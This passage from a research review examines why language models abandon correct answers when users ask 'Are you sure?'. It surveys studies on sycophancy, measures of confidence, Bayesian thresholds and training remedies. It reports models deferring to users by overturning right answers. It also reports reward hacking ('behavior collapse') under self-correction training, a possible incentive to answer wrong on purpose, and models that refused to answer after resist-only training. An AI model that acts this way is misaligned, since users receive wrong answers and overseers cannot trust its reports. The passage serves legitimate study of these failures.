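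Steering the attention heads halved Llama's overturn rate. A random push also lowered the rate by 9 points, so about a third of the effect may come simply from disturbing the heads. Gemma's improvement is less certain. Its percentages fit a test set of 164 questions. If the set was that size, Gemma overturned 35 of 86 right answers before steering and 31 of 90 after.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They ran a model on two versions of a prompt, copied an internal value from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. Most of their tests added a wrong opinion to a multiple-choice question, such as "I believe the answer is (B)".

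The logit lens showed no preference among the options in Llama-3.1-8B until after layer 16, but patching showed that the user's opinion affected the eventual answer from about layer 12. In a control that swapped the labels of two options without stating an opinion, patching had almost no effect before layer 17. The logit lens therefore misses influences that the model has not yet turned into an answer. The tuned lens may miss some of them too, so curves that look alike up to layer 16 don't prove that "Are you sure?" has had no effect by then.

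Chen and colleagues traced the influence of a user's stated opinion to a small set of early attention heads in Llama. Disabling these heads removed most of the model's agreement with wrong opinions and barely affected its accuracy on questions without a stated opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, the influence was spread across more heads. Asking "Are you sure?", which suggests no other answer, acted through a different set of heads that suppress the original correct answer and promote a revised one. A model's resistance to a user's stated opinion may therefore be a poor predictor of how it responds to a bare request to reconsider.

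Two other patching studies deal with agreement more generally. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), copying late-layer values from a run whose prompt included a user's opinion into a run without it made the models more sycophantic, and the reverse swap made them less so. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that, in three models of up to 8 billion parameters, many of the heads that matter for sycophancy also matter for lying. If so, a model that gives way may still represent the right answer internally, although shared heads alone don't prove this.

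The finding about "Are you sure?" is the most relevant to answer wavering, but it concerns a first change from right to wrong. A model that wavers also has to return to the answer it gave up. If the heads suppress whichever answer came last, repeated requests would make the model alternate. If they suppress only the original answer, the model would change its answer once and keep the new one. Patching the second and third rounds of a conversation could distinguish between these possibilities.

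## Whether changing answers shows a lack of confidence

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the 81.3% figure that models "are not confident about their answer". Whether this follows depends on what confidence means. If it means keeping an answer when questioned, the conclusion is true by definition and explains nothing. Researchers can test the conclusion if they define confidence as something they can measure before asking the model to reconsider.

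### Four senses of confidence

The *probability given to the answer* comes from the scores a model assigns to tokens just before it answers. These probabilities are often too high, so researchers may calibrate them by rescaling them to match how often the model is right on a separate set of questions. Developers of many widely used models don't release these probabilities.

*Stated confidence* is how sure a model says it is when asked. Some researchers ask for a number from 0 to 100. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead uses ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

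*Agreement across fresh samples* is how often the model gives the same answer to the same question in separate conversations. For a one-word answer at temperature 1, it follows from the answer's probability, since a "Yes" with a probability of 95% will come up in about 95 of 100 samples. If the model reasons first, its reasoning can lead to different answers in different samples, even when the final word has a probability close to 100% each time, given the reasoning before it. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, also tried a substitute that takes less compute, asking the model how many times out of ten it would call a statement true.

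*Persistence* is how often a model keeps its answer when asked to reconsider. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, call this qualitative confidence because they presume that a highly confident model won't change its answer.

Persistence can differ from the other three because a request to reconsider changes the model's input. A model may give "Yes" a probability of 99% after the question alone and 30% once the conversation also contains "Are you sure?"

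*Confidence Matters* (Li and colleagues, 2024) studied confidence in self-correction by asking models "are you confident?" Zhang and colleagues considered this method too qualitative for further analysis, so they measured the models' provisional answers layer by layer.

### Four explanations for a changed answer

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion suggests that real uncertainty explains the changed answers. If "Yes" and "No" are almost equally probable, a small change in the input can reverse the answer.

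A second explanation is deference to the user. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their replies. According to *Who Flips?*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue that training on such data can reward agreeableness. A model trained this way might give up an answer it strongly favors because the user seems to doubt it.

Changing the answer could also be a reasonable update if the model takes "Are you sure?" as a hint that it has made a mistake. Atwell and colleagues argue more generally that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence, so a change of answer isn't enough to show sycophancy.

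Finally, the model may have learned to change its answers out of habit, as Zhang and colleagues later hypothesize. If the training data contain many conversations in which someone changes an answer after being asked something like "Are you sure?", the model may reproduce that pattern however probable its first answer was.

These explanations overlap. A habit learned from conversations in which people mostly question wrong answers would work well in similar conversations, but badly in an experiment that questions every answer. When Pawitan and Holmes told GPT-4-turbo to think again about a set of logic questions, it corrected 98% of its errors but also abandoned 83% of its right answers. A teacher who gave that instruction only after wrong answers would see the corrections but not the abandoned right answers. Pawitan and Holmes compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic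 but was picking up cues from his handler.

### When a hint justifies a change

Bayes' rule shows how strong a hint has to be. Suppose a model is 90% sure that the answer to a Yes/No question is "Yes", so the odds that it is right are 9 to 1. The user then asks "Are you sure?" Let L be how many times likelier that question is after a wrong answer than after a right one. The new odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{challenge})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{challenge})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{1}{L} = \frac{9}{L}$$

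Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, which means the odds that it is right are 9 to 1. If users are three times as likely to challenge a wrong answer as a right one, a challenge lowers the odds to 3 to 1, and the model should be 75% sure. It should keep its answer, though with less confidence. Changing to "No" is justified only if users are more than nine times as likely to challenge a wrong answer, because at exactly nine times the two answers are equally probable.

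The threshold depends on the model's initial confidence. A model that is 60% sure should change its answer if L is above 1.5, but one that is 99% sure should change only if L is above 99. The threshold is higher with four options than with two, because "Are you sure?" doesn't indicate which alternative is right. If a model is 90% sure and the other three options share the remaining 10% equally, L has to be above 27.

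Experimental scripts that question every answer are as likely to question a right answer as a wrong one, so L is 1, but the model can't detect this at first. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to "Yes", and the user is either an expert who questions only wrong answers or someone who questions everything. When the user questions "Yes", L is above 9 only if the model had assigned more than an 89% probability to the user being the expert. In that case, it should change to "No". If the user then questions "No" as well, the user can't be the expert, because one of the two answers must be right. The model should return to "Yes" with its original 90% confidence and stay there.

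A model that reasons this way changes its answer at most twice. If the expert sometimes questions right answers too, the model may take longer to settle, but it should still eventually treat the expert's challenges as uninformative. Reasonable updating could therefore explain one change and perhaps a second, but not seven or more changes on four in five questions.

However, a small mistake in the reasoning would be enough to cause wavering. Suppose the model treats each "Are you sure?" as new evidence against its latest answer and ignores that the user has already questioned the other answer. If L is 20, its probability for "Yes" goes from 90% to 31%, back to 90%, and so on with each question.

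Atwell and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to the probabilities that models state. They ask a model how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome. They use these replies to calculate how likely the model should consider the outcome after seeing the evidence, and compare this with the probability it actually gives. The test doesn't require known correct answers, so they could use it on moral judgments, cultural norms and predictions of how a conversation will end.

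To separate deference from ordinary updating, researchers compare the model's estimates when the prompt contains no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's opinion. They count any extra shift toward the user's opinion, compared with a third party's, as sycophancy. In their example, a model moves from 70% to 95% after hearing only the user's opinion. By Bayes' rule, that shift would be justified only if the user were about eight times likelier to hold that opinion when it is true than when it is false.

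Atwell and colleagues found robust evidence of sycophantic shifts. Sycophancy made most models that already updated too much significantly less consistent with Bayes' rule, but it can accidentally bring a model that updates too little closer to the right figure. Their prompts state what the user believes, so the results don't show how much weight a bare "Are you sure?" deserves. Researchers could adapt the method by asking models how often people question right and wrong answers, which would give each model's own value of L.

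### Persistence compared with the other measures

Pawitan and Holmes measured persistence, stated confidence and token probability on the same questions. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 at temperature 0, mainly on 187 Yes/No questions about causes and 250 logical arguments to classify as valid or invalid. The models answered without explanation and were then told "Please think again carefully".

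In a second version, the prompt explained, "We always ask our LLM to double-check their answers." In a third, the model had to state its confidence before receiving that same prompt. The table shows the results, in percent, for the questions about causes.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with stated confidence of 95 or more | 40 | 78 | 86 |
| Changed after "Please think again carefully" | 17 | 61 | 87 |
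| Changed when told that double-checking is routine | 4 | 50 | 71 |
| Changed after the same message, having first stated its confidence | 2 | 33 | 1 |

The models that stated high confidence most often also changed their answers most often. Within each model, higher confidence was only weakly associated with keeping an answer. Mistral kept 16% of the answers whose confidence it had rated 95 or higher in a separate session, and none of those it had rated lower.

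Mistral's change rate also fell from 71% to 1% when it had to state its confidence first. Its initial uncertainty was the same in both cases, so uncertainty alone can't explain the difference. Having already stated high confidence may have led the model to stay consistent by keeping its answer.

The mismatch between confidence and persistence was clearest on the logical arguments. GPT-4-turbo stated a confidence of 100 for every answer, although only 66% of its first answers were right. The median token probability was above 99.5%, and at that probability two fresh samples at temperature 1 would agree about 99% of the time. Yet the model changed 88% of its answers when told to think again.

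On the questions about causes, 89% of the answers GPT-4-turbo kept were right, compared with 58% of the first answers it later changed. Answers with higher token probabilities were also less likely to change. So the model's uncertainty affects which answers change, but it can't explain how many do.

Pawitan and Holmes also twice asked the two GPT models to think again and took the majority of the three answers. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on the logical arguments was 66% for the first answer, 45% for the second and about 67% for the majority. With two options, the majority differs from the second answer only if the model changes its answer and then changes it back, so GPT-4-turbo must have done this on at least a fifth of the questions.

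Persistence also varied between versions of a model. On the logical arguments, the original GPT-4 changed 83% of its answers, while GPT-4o changed 18%. Mistral Large behaved much like GPT-4o, but its successor, Mistral Large 2, changed 98%. Overall accuracy was similar across these models. Pawitan and Holmes speculate that models with more parameters change their answers more often, but OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its models. Differences in training could produce the same pattern, as the habit explanation would predict.

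They conclude that these models have no "internally coherent sense of confidence". They go further than Zhang and colleagues by denying that persistence and the other measures reflect a single underlying quantity.

### Confidence before and after advice

In most experiments the model can see its first answer when it reconsiders. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested what happens when it can't. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, recorded the calibrated probability of the chosen answer, and then asked for a final answer. The second message either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice from a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was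 replaced with "xx".

Most of the results are for Gemma 3 12B at temperature 1. When the adviser disagreed, the model changed 85.0% of its answers if it couldn't see its first answer and 39.2% if it could. With no advice and the first answer hidden, it changed about 12%, judging by the reported averages. With no advice and the first answer visible, it changed none, although it was told it could.

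Seeing its earlier answer made Gemma less likely to change it only when Gemma treated the answer as its own. When told that another model had written the answers, Gemma changed 33.2% of them when they were visible and 31.3% when they were hidden. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related "ownership bias" in six open-weight models, which assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical ones from a user.

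Copying the displayed answer doesn't explain the effect. In a test that asked which of two numbers was even, Kumaran and colleagues sometimes replaced Gemma's right answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed its answer in 8.8% of cases when it was shown the right one, but when it was shown the wrong one, it rejected it in 74.5% of cases.

Initial confidence strongly predicted which answers changed. When the first answer was hidden and the advice disagreed with it, the change rate dropped steeply above a certain level of confidence. Under Bayes' rule, a model answering a Yes/No question should switch only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. The next table compares the observed threshold with the Bayesian one. The Bayesian column is a calculation and is not from the paper.

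| Stated accuracy of the adviser (%) | A Bayesian would change if less sure than (%) | Gemma changed more than half its answers if less sure than (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 77 |
| 60 | 60 | 92 |
| 70 | 70 | 96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its disagreement is no reason to change an answer. Yet Gemma treated this adviser's disagreement as if it were more than three times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one. Averaged over all levels of adviser accuracy, disagreement changed the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreement changed it only 1.1 times as much.

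Kumaran and colleagues argue that this asymmetry rules out simple sycophancy, which should exaggerate agreement as well as disagreement. They propose that the model favors its own answer when that answer is visible and, separately, overreacts to contradiction. The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, gives the same account. The argument against sycophancy is weaker for ordinary conversations, because the advice here came from another model, not from a user the model might try to please.

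These two effects can explain why a model may seem both stubborn and easily swayed. They don't by themselves explain repeated changes, because the experiment had only one round of advice. In a long conversation, a model may also become less attached to its earlier answers after the first reversal, when both answers are its own. This fits the finding that counterarguments have more influence when they are attributed to the model itself.

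### What stated confidence predicts

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence estimates the chance that its answer is right. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, without being told that a decision would follow. They then saw their answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know".

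In four models answering two sets of questions without extended reasoning, stated confidence generally predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness. On the ten-class scale, the gap in AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.05 to 0.26. Calibrated token probabilities predicted both about equally well in most cases, and they predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern for stated confidence.

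Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect whether the model will stand by its answer. Kumaran didn't question the models' answers, so this is compatible with Mistral abandoning 84% of the answers it rated 95 or higher. A model can be ready to present an answer to a user and still drop it as soon as the user asks it to reconsider.

Models that state high confidence also change their answers in debates with other models. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had two models debate questions about cause and effect. In 577 cases, the model that spoke first gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence and the debate corrected it. Models that changed their minds usually became considerably more confident afterwards. Many of the changes may have been justified, because the opposing model had supplied arguments.

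### Whether the user's approval matters

If models change their answers to please the user, they should do so less when the user can't see the result. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this prediction on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right.

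The models changed their answers to match the user's claim about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer as when told that the user would. A separate check confirmed that they could distinguish the two conditions. In other tests, a claim from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool changed their answers far more often than one from the user. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

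Models still followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which is consistent with Atwell and colleagues' findings. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models that defer to users are updating on new information but counting the user's word too heavily. As further evidence, they found that removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open-source models also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

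Shapira and colleagues also measured how often models adopted a suggested answer when half of the suggestions were right. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. For suggestions from credible sources, the figures were 27% and 98%. A low rate of change may therefore reflect a general reluctance to revise rather than better judgment. They note that the contrast could also come from differences in how strongly each model favors its first answer, so confidence, in the sense of answer probability, may still play a role.

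The private-grader test is evidence against the idea that the model is seeking approval in the moment. But training that rewarded agreement could still have given the model a tendency to agree regardless of who is watching. The tests also used explicit claims, so their results may not apply to a bare "Are you sure?"

### Predictions and findings

The next table sets out what each explanation would predict if it were the only cause.

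| Explanation | Which answers change | Over many rounds | If the request expresses no doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real uncertainty | Those with low probability | No more changes than coin tosses on Yes/No questions | About as many changes |
| Deference | Any the user seems to doubt | Alternation while the doubt continues | Few or none |
| Reasonable update | Those the hint makes less probable than an alternative | Settling once the hints prove uninformative | None |
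| Learned habit | Any, after familiar wording | Alternation if the habit applies every time | Few, unless the wording is familiar |
| Findings | Less probable answers more often, but also many with very high probability | More changes than coin tosses for GPT-3.5-turbo on BoolQ; fewer with each step in Krishna's test | None for Gemma 3 12B with its answer visible; little change in accuracy for Gemini 1.5 Flash |

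Real uncertainty explains part of the first column but not the other two. Reasonable updating is consistent with the difference between neutral requests and those that express doubt, but not with the number of changes. Models also gave too much weight to disagreement in the one experiment that stated exactly how reliable the adviser was.

Deference or habit could explain the repeated changes, and existing experiments don't separate the two well. Between versions of GPT-4 and Mistral, persistence changed a great deal while accuracy stayed about the same, but new training could have altered either deference or habit. Some wording in Krishna's exchange about Canada looks more like habit. GPT-3.5 began all three revisions by apologizing for the confusion, though nobody had complained, and it did so even when returning to its first answer.

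To test Zhang and colleagues' conclusion directly on GPT-3.5-turbo, one could group the BoolQ questions by the probability of the model's first answer and compare how often answers change in each group. If real uncertainty were the main cause, answers that started at 55% would change far more often than those that started at 99%. Similar rates would suggest that the request to reconsider was the main cause.

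## Attempts to make answers more stable

Trying a remedy for one suspected cause of answer changes also tests whether that cause matters. On the BoolQ questions, Zhang and colleagues tried both repeating the question in the request to reconsider and training the model to keep right answers.

### Repeating the question

In one study, prompt attribution suggested that models overturn right answers when the request to reconsider, which comes last in the input, has more influence on the output than the question. The study therefore tested repeating the original question at the end of the request.

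The table shows the results of both remedies, in percent, after models were asked "Are you sure?" Zhang and colleagues report all the overturn rates, as well as the correction rates without a remedy. The other figures are calculated from their accuracy scores.

| Model | Remedy | Overturn rate | Correction rate | All answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 11.3 | 29.0 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | Question repeated | 6.0 | 29 | 10 |
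| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 0 | 25 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 34.0 | 52.3 | 39 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Question repeated | 23.1 | 39 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Fine-tuning | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 58.8 | 67.7 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Question repeated | 52.8 | 64 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 0 | 2 | 1 |

When the question was repeated, GPT-4o overturned about half as many right answers as before and corrected just as many wrong ones. GPT-3.5-turbo became less likely to change its answers, whether right or wrong. Llama-3.1-8B still overturned more than half of its right answers, so the position of the question explains little of its behavior.

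The effect of putting the question last also depends on how the request is worded. Zhang and colleagues tested this change on the two GPT models with all five of their prompts, and the overturn rate rose in four of the ten cases. The largest rise, from 26.4% to 36.7%, was for GPT-3.5-turbo when the prompt suggested a different answer. If the order of the input were the main problem, this change should have helped there too.

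### Fine-tuning on a few kept answers

For the second remedy, Zhang and colleagues took exchanges in which a model had changed a right answer to a wrong one, and they replaced the wrong answer with the right one. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on the edited exchanges, using four examples for Llama and ten for each GPT model, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepts. They report that this cost $0.004 and took three minutes.

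The overturn rate fell to 0 in all three models. In a separate test of different training-set sizes, the rate was 0.5% for GPT-4o and 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B with the same numbers of examples.

Zhang and colleagues used only training examples in which the model kept its first answer, deliberately leaving out exchanges in which it corrected a mistake. They don't report the effect on correction rates, but it can be calculated from their accuracy figures. With an overturn rate of 0, the correction rate is the accuracy gain divided by the share of answers that were wrong at first.

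GPT-3.5-turbo initially got 25.4% of its answers wrong and gained 1.6 points, so it corrected about 6% of its mistakes, down from 52%. Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.7 points, so it corrected about 2%, down from 68%. Both models almost stopped changing their answers. GPT-4o still corrected about 25% of its mistakes, or 23% if its initial accuracy was the 84.1% given elsewhere in the paper.

After being asked to reconsider, all three models were more accurate than they had been without fine-tuning, because they no longer changed right answers to wrong ones. However, when a user questions a wrong answer, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo repeats it about 94% of the time.

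GPT-3.5-turbo also accepted fewer correct suggestions after fine-tuning. When the user suggests the other answer to a Yes/No question, the suggestion is correct whenever the model's first answer was wrong. By a similar calculation, the model accepted about 40% of these correct suggestions before fine-tuning and about 5% afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues see the result as support for their view that models change answers out of habit when given this kind of prompt. Ten examples can't teach a model the answers to thousands of questions, so missing knowledge was evidently not the reason it abandoned correct answers. Uncertainty could still be the reason, since training can make a model repeat an answer to which it assigns a probability of only 55%. Zhang and colleagues also plot examples in which Llama's provisional answers waver less from layer to layer after fine-tuning and look more like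 those for the first answer. A model that had only learned to copy its first answer could produce the same curves.

GPT-4o's results are harder to explain as copying, because it changed about 4% of its answers and nearly every change was a correction. It must have had some way to detect wrong answers, even though its replies were limited to one word.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) saw a similar loss of corrections with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition math problems. After they fine-tuned the model on wrong solutions paired with right ones, it changed about 7% of its right answers and corrected about 11% of its wrong ones. When they added examples to the training data in which both solutions were right, both rates fell to zero.

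### Transfer to harder tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned GPT models on the longer tasks, without training them on those tasks. The table shows overturn rates in percent, with the number of successful first attempts that failed the second time in brackets. These counts are calculated from the percentages and the size of each test.

| Task | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | GPT-3.5-turbo before | GPT-3.5-turbo after |
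|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 76.6 (36) | 68.1 (32) | 76.5 (13) | 41.2 (7) |
| Questions about a text | 17.9 (12) | 6.0 (4) | 19.7 (12) | 13.1 (8) |
| Programming | 21.9 (28) | 7.0 (9) | 28.3 (28) | 25.3 (25) |

All six rates fell, but the transfer is weak for GPT-4o on chores and GPT-3.5-turbo on programming. The differences there are four chores and three programs, respectively, and could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's improvement on programming is the clearest of the six.

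The models kept their ability to correct mistakes on these tasks, though they had lost it on BoolQ. GPT-3.5-turbo's correction rate on programming rose from 17.7% to about 32%. These tasks require the model to produce a whole new attempt, so a habit of repeating a single word may not carry over.

### What prompts can do

Prompts can also make a model less likely to change its answers, but it then usually corrects fewer of its mistakes. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B three kinds of request on three tests, including BoolQ. When they just asked the question again, the model overturned 9.1% of its right answers on average and corrected 29.3% of its wrong ones. A prompt stressing confidence in right answers lowered these rates to 3.8% and 14.6%. A prompt telling the model to look for errors raised them to 32.2% and 48.7%.

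The same trade-off appeared with four worked examples in the prompt. The model changed fewer answers, both right and wrong, when more of the examples showed a right answer being kept.

Asking the model to reason may work better than telling it to be firm. Xie and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their follow-up questions to ChatGPT. On StrategyQA, where the follow-ups questioned the answer without contradicting it, the overturn rate fell from 55.7% to 25.0%. On a set of arithmetic problems, where the follow-ups suggested a wrong answer, it fell from 66.7% to 8.3%. Adding "This is very important to my career" to the follow-up had little effect on StrategyQA.

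With the reasoning prompt, ChatGPT often went back over the question instead of immediately admitting a mistake. This suggests that many of its answer changes were a reflex that reasoning can interrupt. But the experiment used these follow-ups only after correct answers, so it can't show how the prompt affects how often ChatGPT corrects wrong ones.

### Training on right and wrong first answers

Xie and colleagues also developed a training method, Unwavering-FQ, that covers both right and wrong first answers. They collected 4,600 questions and had ChatGPT generate conversations in which someone questions the answer. To get the behavior they wanted, they added a hidden hint, which was "Believe yourself" after a right answer and the correct answer after a wrong one. They reversed the hints to produce bad examples, and removed all the hints before training.

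They ranked the possible outcomes in this order:

1. a right answer that the model keeps
2. a wrong answer that it corrects
3. a wrong answer that it keeps
4. a right answer that it abandons.

Vicuna-7B, a small open model, was fine-tuned on 3,600 good conversations. It was then trained on 2,600 pairs of good and bad conversations using direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. On follow-up wordings that were not in the training data, the average overturn rate fell from 54.9% to 22.1%, and the correction rate rose from 15.8% to 27.1%.

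Unlike the few-example method, this training improved both rates. The correction rate rose in the first stage, then fell from 28.4% to 27.1% in the second. Xie and colleagues suspect that their ranking caused the drop, since it puts keeping a right answer above correcting a wrong one.

The averages need some care, however, because they include arithmetic problems on which Vicuna got only 3% to 4% right before training and about 66% after, so the model learned more than how to handle challenges. On StrategyQA, the overturn rate fell from about 62% to 22%, but the trained model got only 47% of its first answers right. That is no better than guessing on true-or-false questions, so many of the correct answers it kept may have been lucky guesses.

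### Resisting and accepting persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested the effect of rewarding only firmness in training. They had two small models debate trivia questions, and branched each debate to record how it would have gone with different replies. A reply scored higher if it led to more right answers later. They used the scores to train models to resist wrong arguments, to accept right ones, or to do both equally.

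Half of the conversations in the main test challenge a right answer, and the other half offer the right answer to a model that answered wrongly. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which two Llama-3.1 models ended on the right answer.

| Training | 8B, right answer challenged | 8B, wrong answer challenged | 70B, right answer challenged | 70B, wrong answer challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
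| None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Accept only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Training the 8B model only to resist changing its answers doubled its success at defending correct ones but cut its acceptance of valid corrections by two thirds. The same training made the 70B model worse at both, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. Training the models both to defend correct answers and to accept valid corrections made both models better at both.

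**Example – a goal in the 1966 World Cup final**

One question is who besides Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. The model being tested has claimed that nobody did, and another model correctly names Martin Peters. The model trained only to resist persuasion insists that Peters's goal was an own goal by the German player Helmut Haller. The model trained both to resist and to accept persuasion accepts the correction.

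These conversations are not intrinsic because they supply an alternative answer and reasons for it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tried the message "I don't think so. Are you sure?", which expresses disagreement without suggesting an answer. The untrained 70B model's accuracy dropped from 73.1% before the message to 40.1% after it. With balanced training, accuracy was 73.2% before and 73.4% after. They describe this as eliminating flip-flopping, but they report only accuracy, not how many answers changed.

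They also found that the probabilities the balanced 8B model gave to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted with 96% accuracy whether it would switch. How confident the other model sounded made no significant difference. So after this training, answer changes depend largely on which answer the model rates as more probable, as they should if uncertainty is the cause. The researchers don't report the same analysis for the untrained model, so it isn't clear how much of this is due to the training.

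### Rewarding corrections

Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training favors those that score well. Simply rewarding a right second answer didn't teach the model to correct itself. Instead, the model learned to earn the reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, which they call "behavior collapse".

Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first trains the model to improve its second answer while holding its first answers close to those of the original model, so that it can't succeed just by answering better the first time. The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

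$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. The reward for the second answer is therefore 1 for keeping a right answer, 1 + α for correcting a wrong one, 0 for staying wrong and −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Xie and colleagues instead rank keeping a right answer above correcting a wrong one.

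Such a bonus could encourage a model to give a wrong first answer on purpose and then correct it. That doesn't seem to have happened, since first-answer accuracy on the math problems rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

Kumar and colleagues report changes as shares of all problems, converted here to overturn and correction rates. Gemini 1.5 Flash's overturn rate fell from 30% to 2%, and its correction rate rose from 10% to 14.5%. On programming problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro's overturn rate fell from 9% to 6%, and its correction rate rose from 17% to 32%. Without the bonus, the second math answer improved accuracy by 2.6 points instead of 4.4.

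Later methods have the model judge its answer before revising it. In *PAG* (2025), the model checks its latest answer, writes a new one only if it judges that answer wrong, and stops once it judges an answer correct. The paper presents this as a remedy for behavior collapse. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) trains a model to alternate between proposing solutions and checking them within a single response. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) deals with conversations in which the user adds facts or corrects earlier ones, so the new information may require the model to change its answer.

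### Why a low change count is a poor target

A model that never changes its answers also keeps its wrong ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, found something close to this in models trained by reinforcement learning to answer in a single turn. When such a model failed to solve a problem in five attempts, it gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70% of cases. This training concentrates probability on fewer answers, so the model is more likely to repeat an answer whether or not it is right.

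Their own remedy pushes the other way. The model sees "Try again" only after a wrong answer, and loses reward for repeating itself. With T attempts and E different answers among them, the penalty is

$$\lambda\left(1 - \frac{E}{T}\right)$$

where λ sets its size. Training of this kind raised success within five attempts by up to 14%. But the model never has to defend a right answer, so it could learn that a request to try again always means it was wrong. In ordinary use, where people also question right answers, that lesson could increase wavering.

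Studies of remedies should report both the overturn rate and the correction rate, because a single score can hide whether a model kept its answers or made changes that cancelled out. Yang and colleagues propose a score that places final accuracy between a lower and an upper bound and equals 0.5 for any model whose accuracy doesn't change. On BoolQ, DeepSeek's 67B chat model started and finished at 69.8% accuracy, so it gets the same score as a model that never changes an answer, even though it overturned 10.1% of its right answers and corrected 23.4% of its wrong ones.

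### Tests over many rounds

Zhang and colleagues do not report testing either of their remedies over ten rounds. Kumar and colleagues trained and tested SCoRe with one round of correction and warn that later rounds may be less effective. Liu and colleagues tested up to five attempts, but continued only after wrong answers.

Xie and colleagues come closest to testing repeated reconsideration, using three different follow-ups in a row: a question, a disagreement and a suggested wrong answer. By the third, the original Vicuna-7B had lost 79.6% of its initially correct StrategyQA answers, compared with 33.3% for the trained model. The training conversations contained only one follow-up, so the benefit carried over to longer conversations. However, only the first follow-up prompts the model to reconsider without disagreeing or suggesting an answer, and the results don't show how often answers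 changed back.

Indirect evidence on repeating the question comes from a test by He and colleagues that used reworded questions. Accuracy held up for Gemini 1.5 Flash but not for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

If the one-round rates stayed fixed, repeating the question would lower GPT-3.5-turbo's projected number of answer changes over ten rounds from 4.1 to 2.9. Fine-tuning would reduce the number much further. A model that never overturns a right answer can change its answer to a Yes/No question at most once, from wrong to right.

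The rates may change from round to round, judging by GPT-3.5-turbo's ten-round count, and each fine-tuning example contains only one request to reconsider. Running the ten-round test on the fine-tuned model would show whether it keeps its answers when asked repeatedly. If it first switched in a later round, the accumulated requests would probably be the cause, because the conversation would contain no earlier switch to copy.
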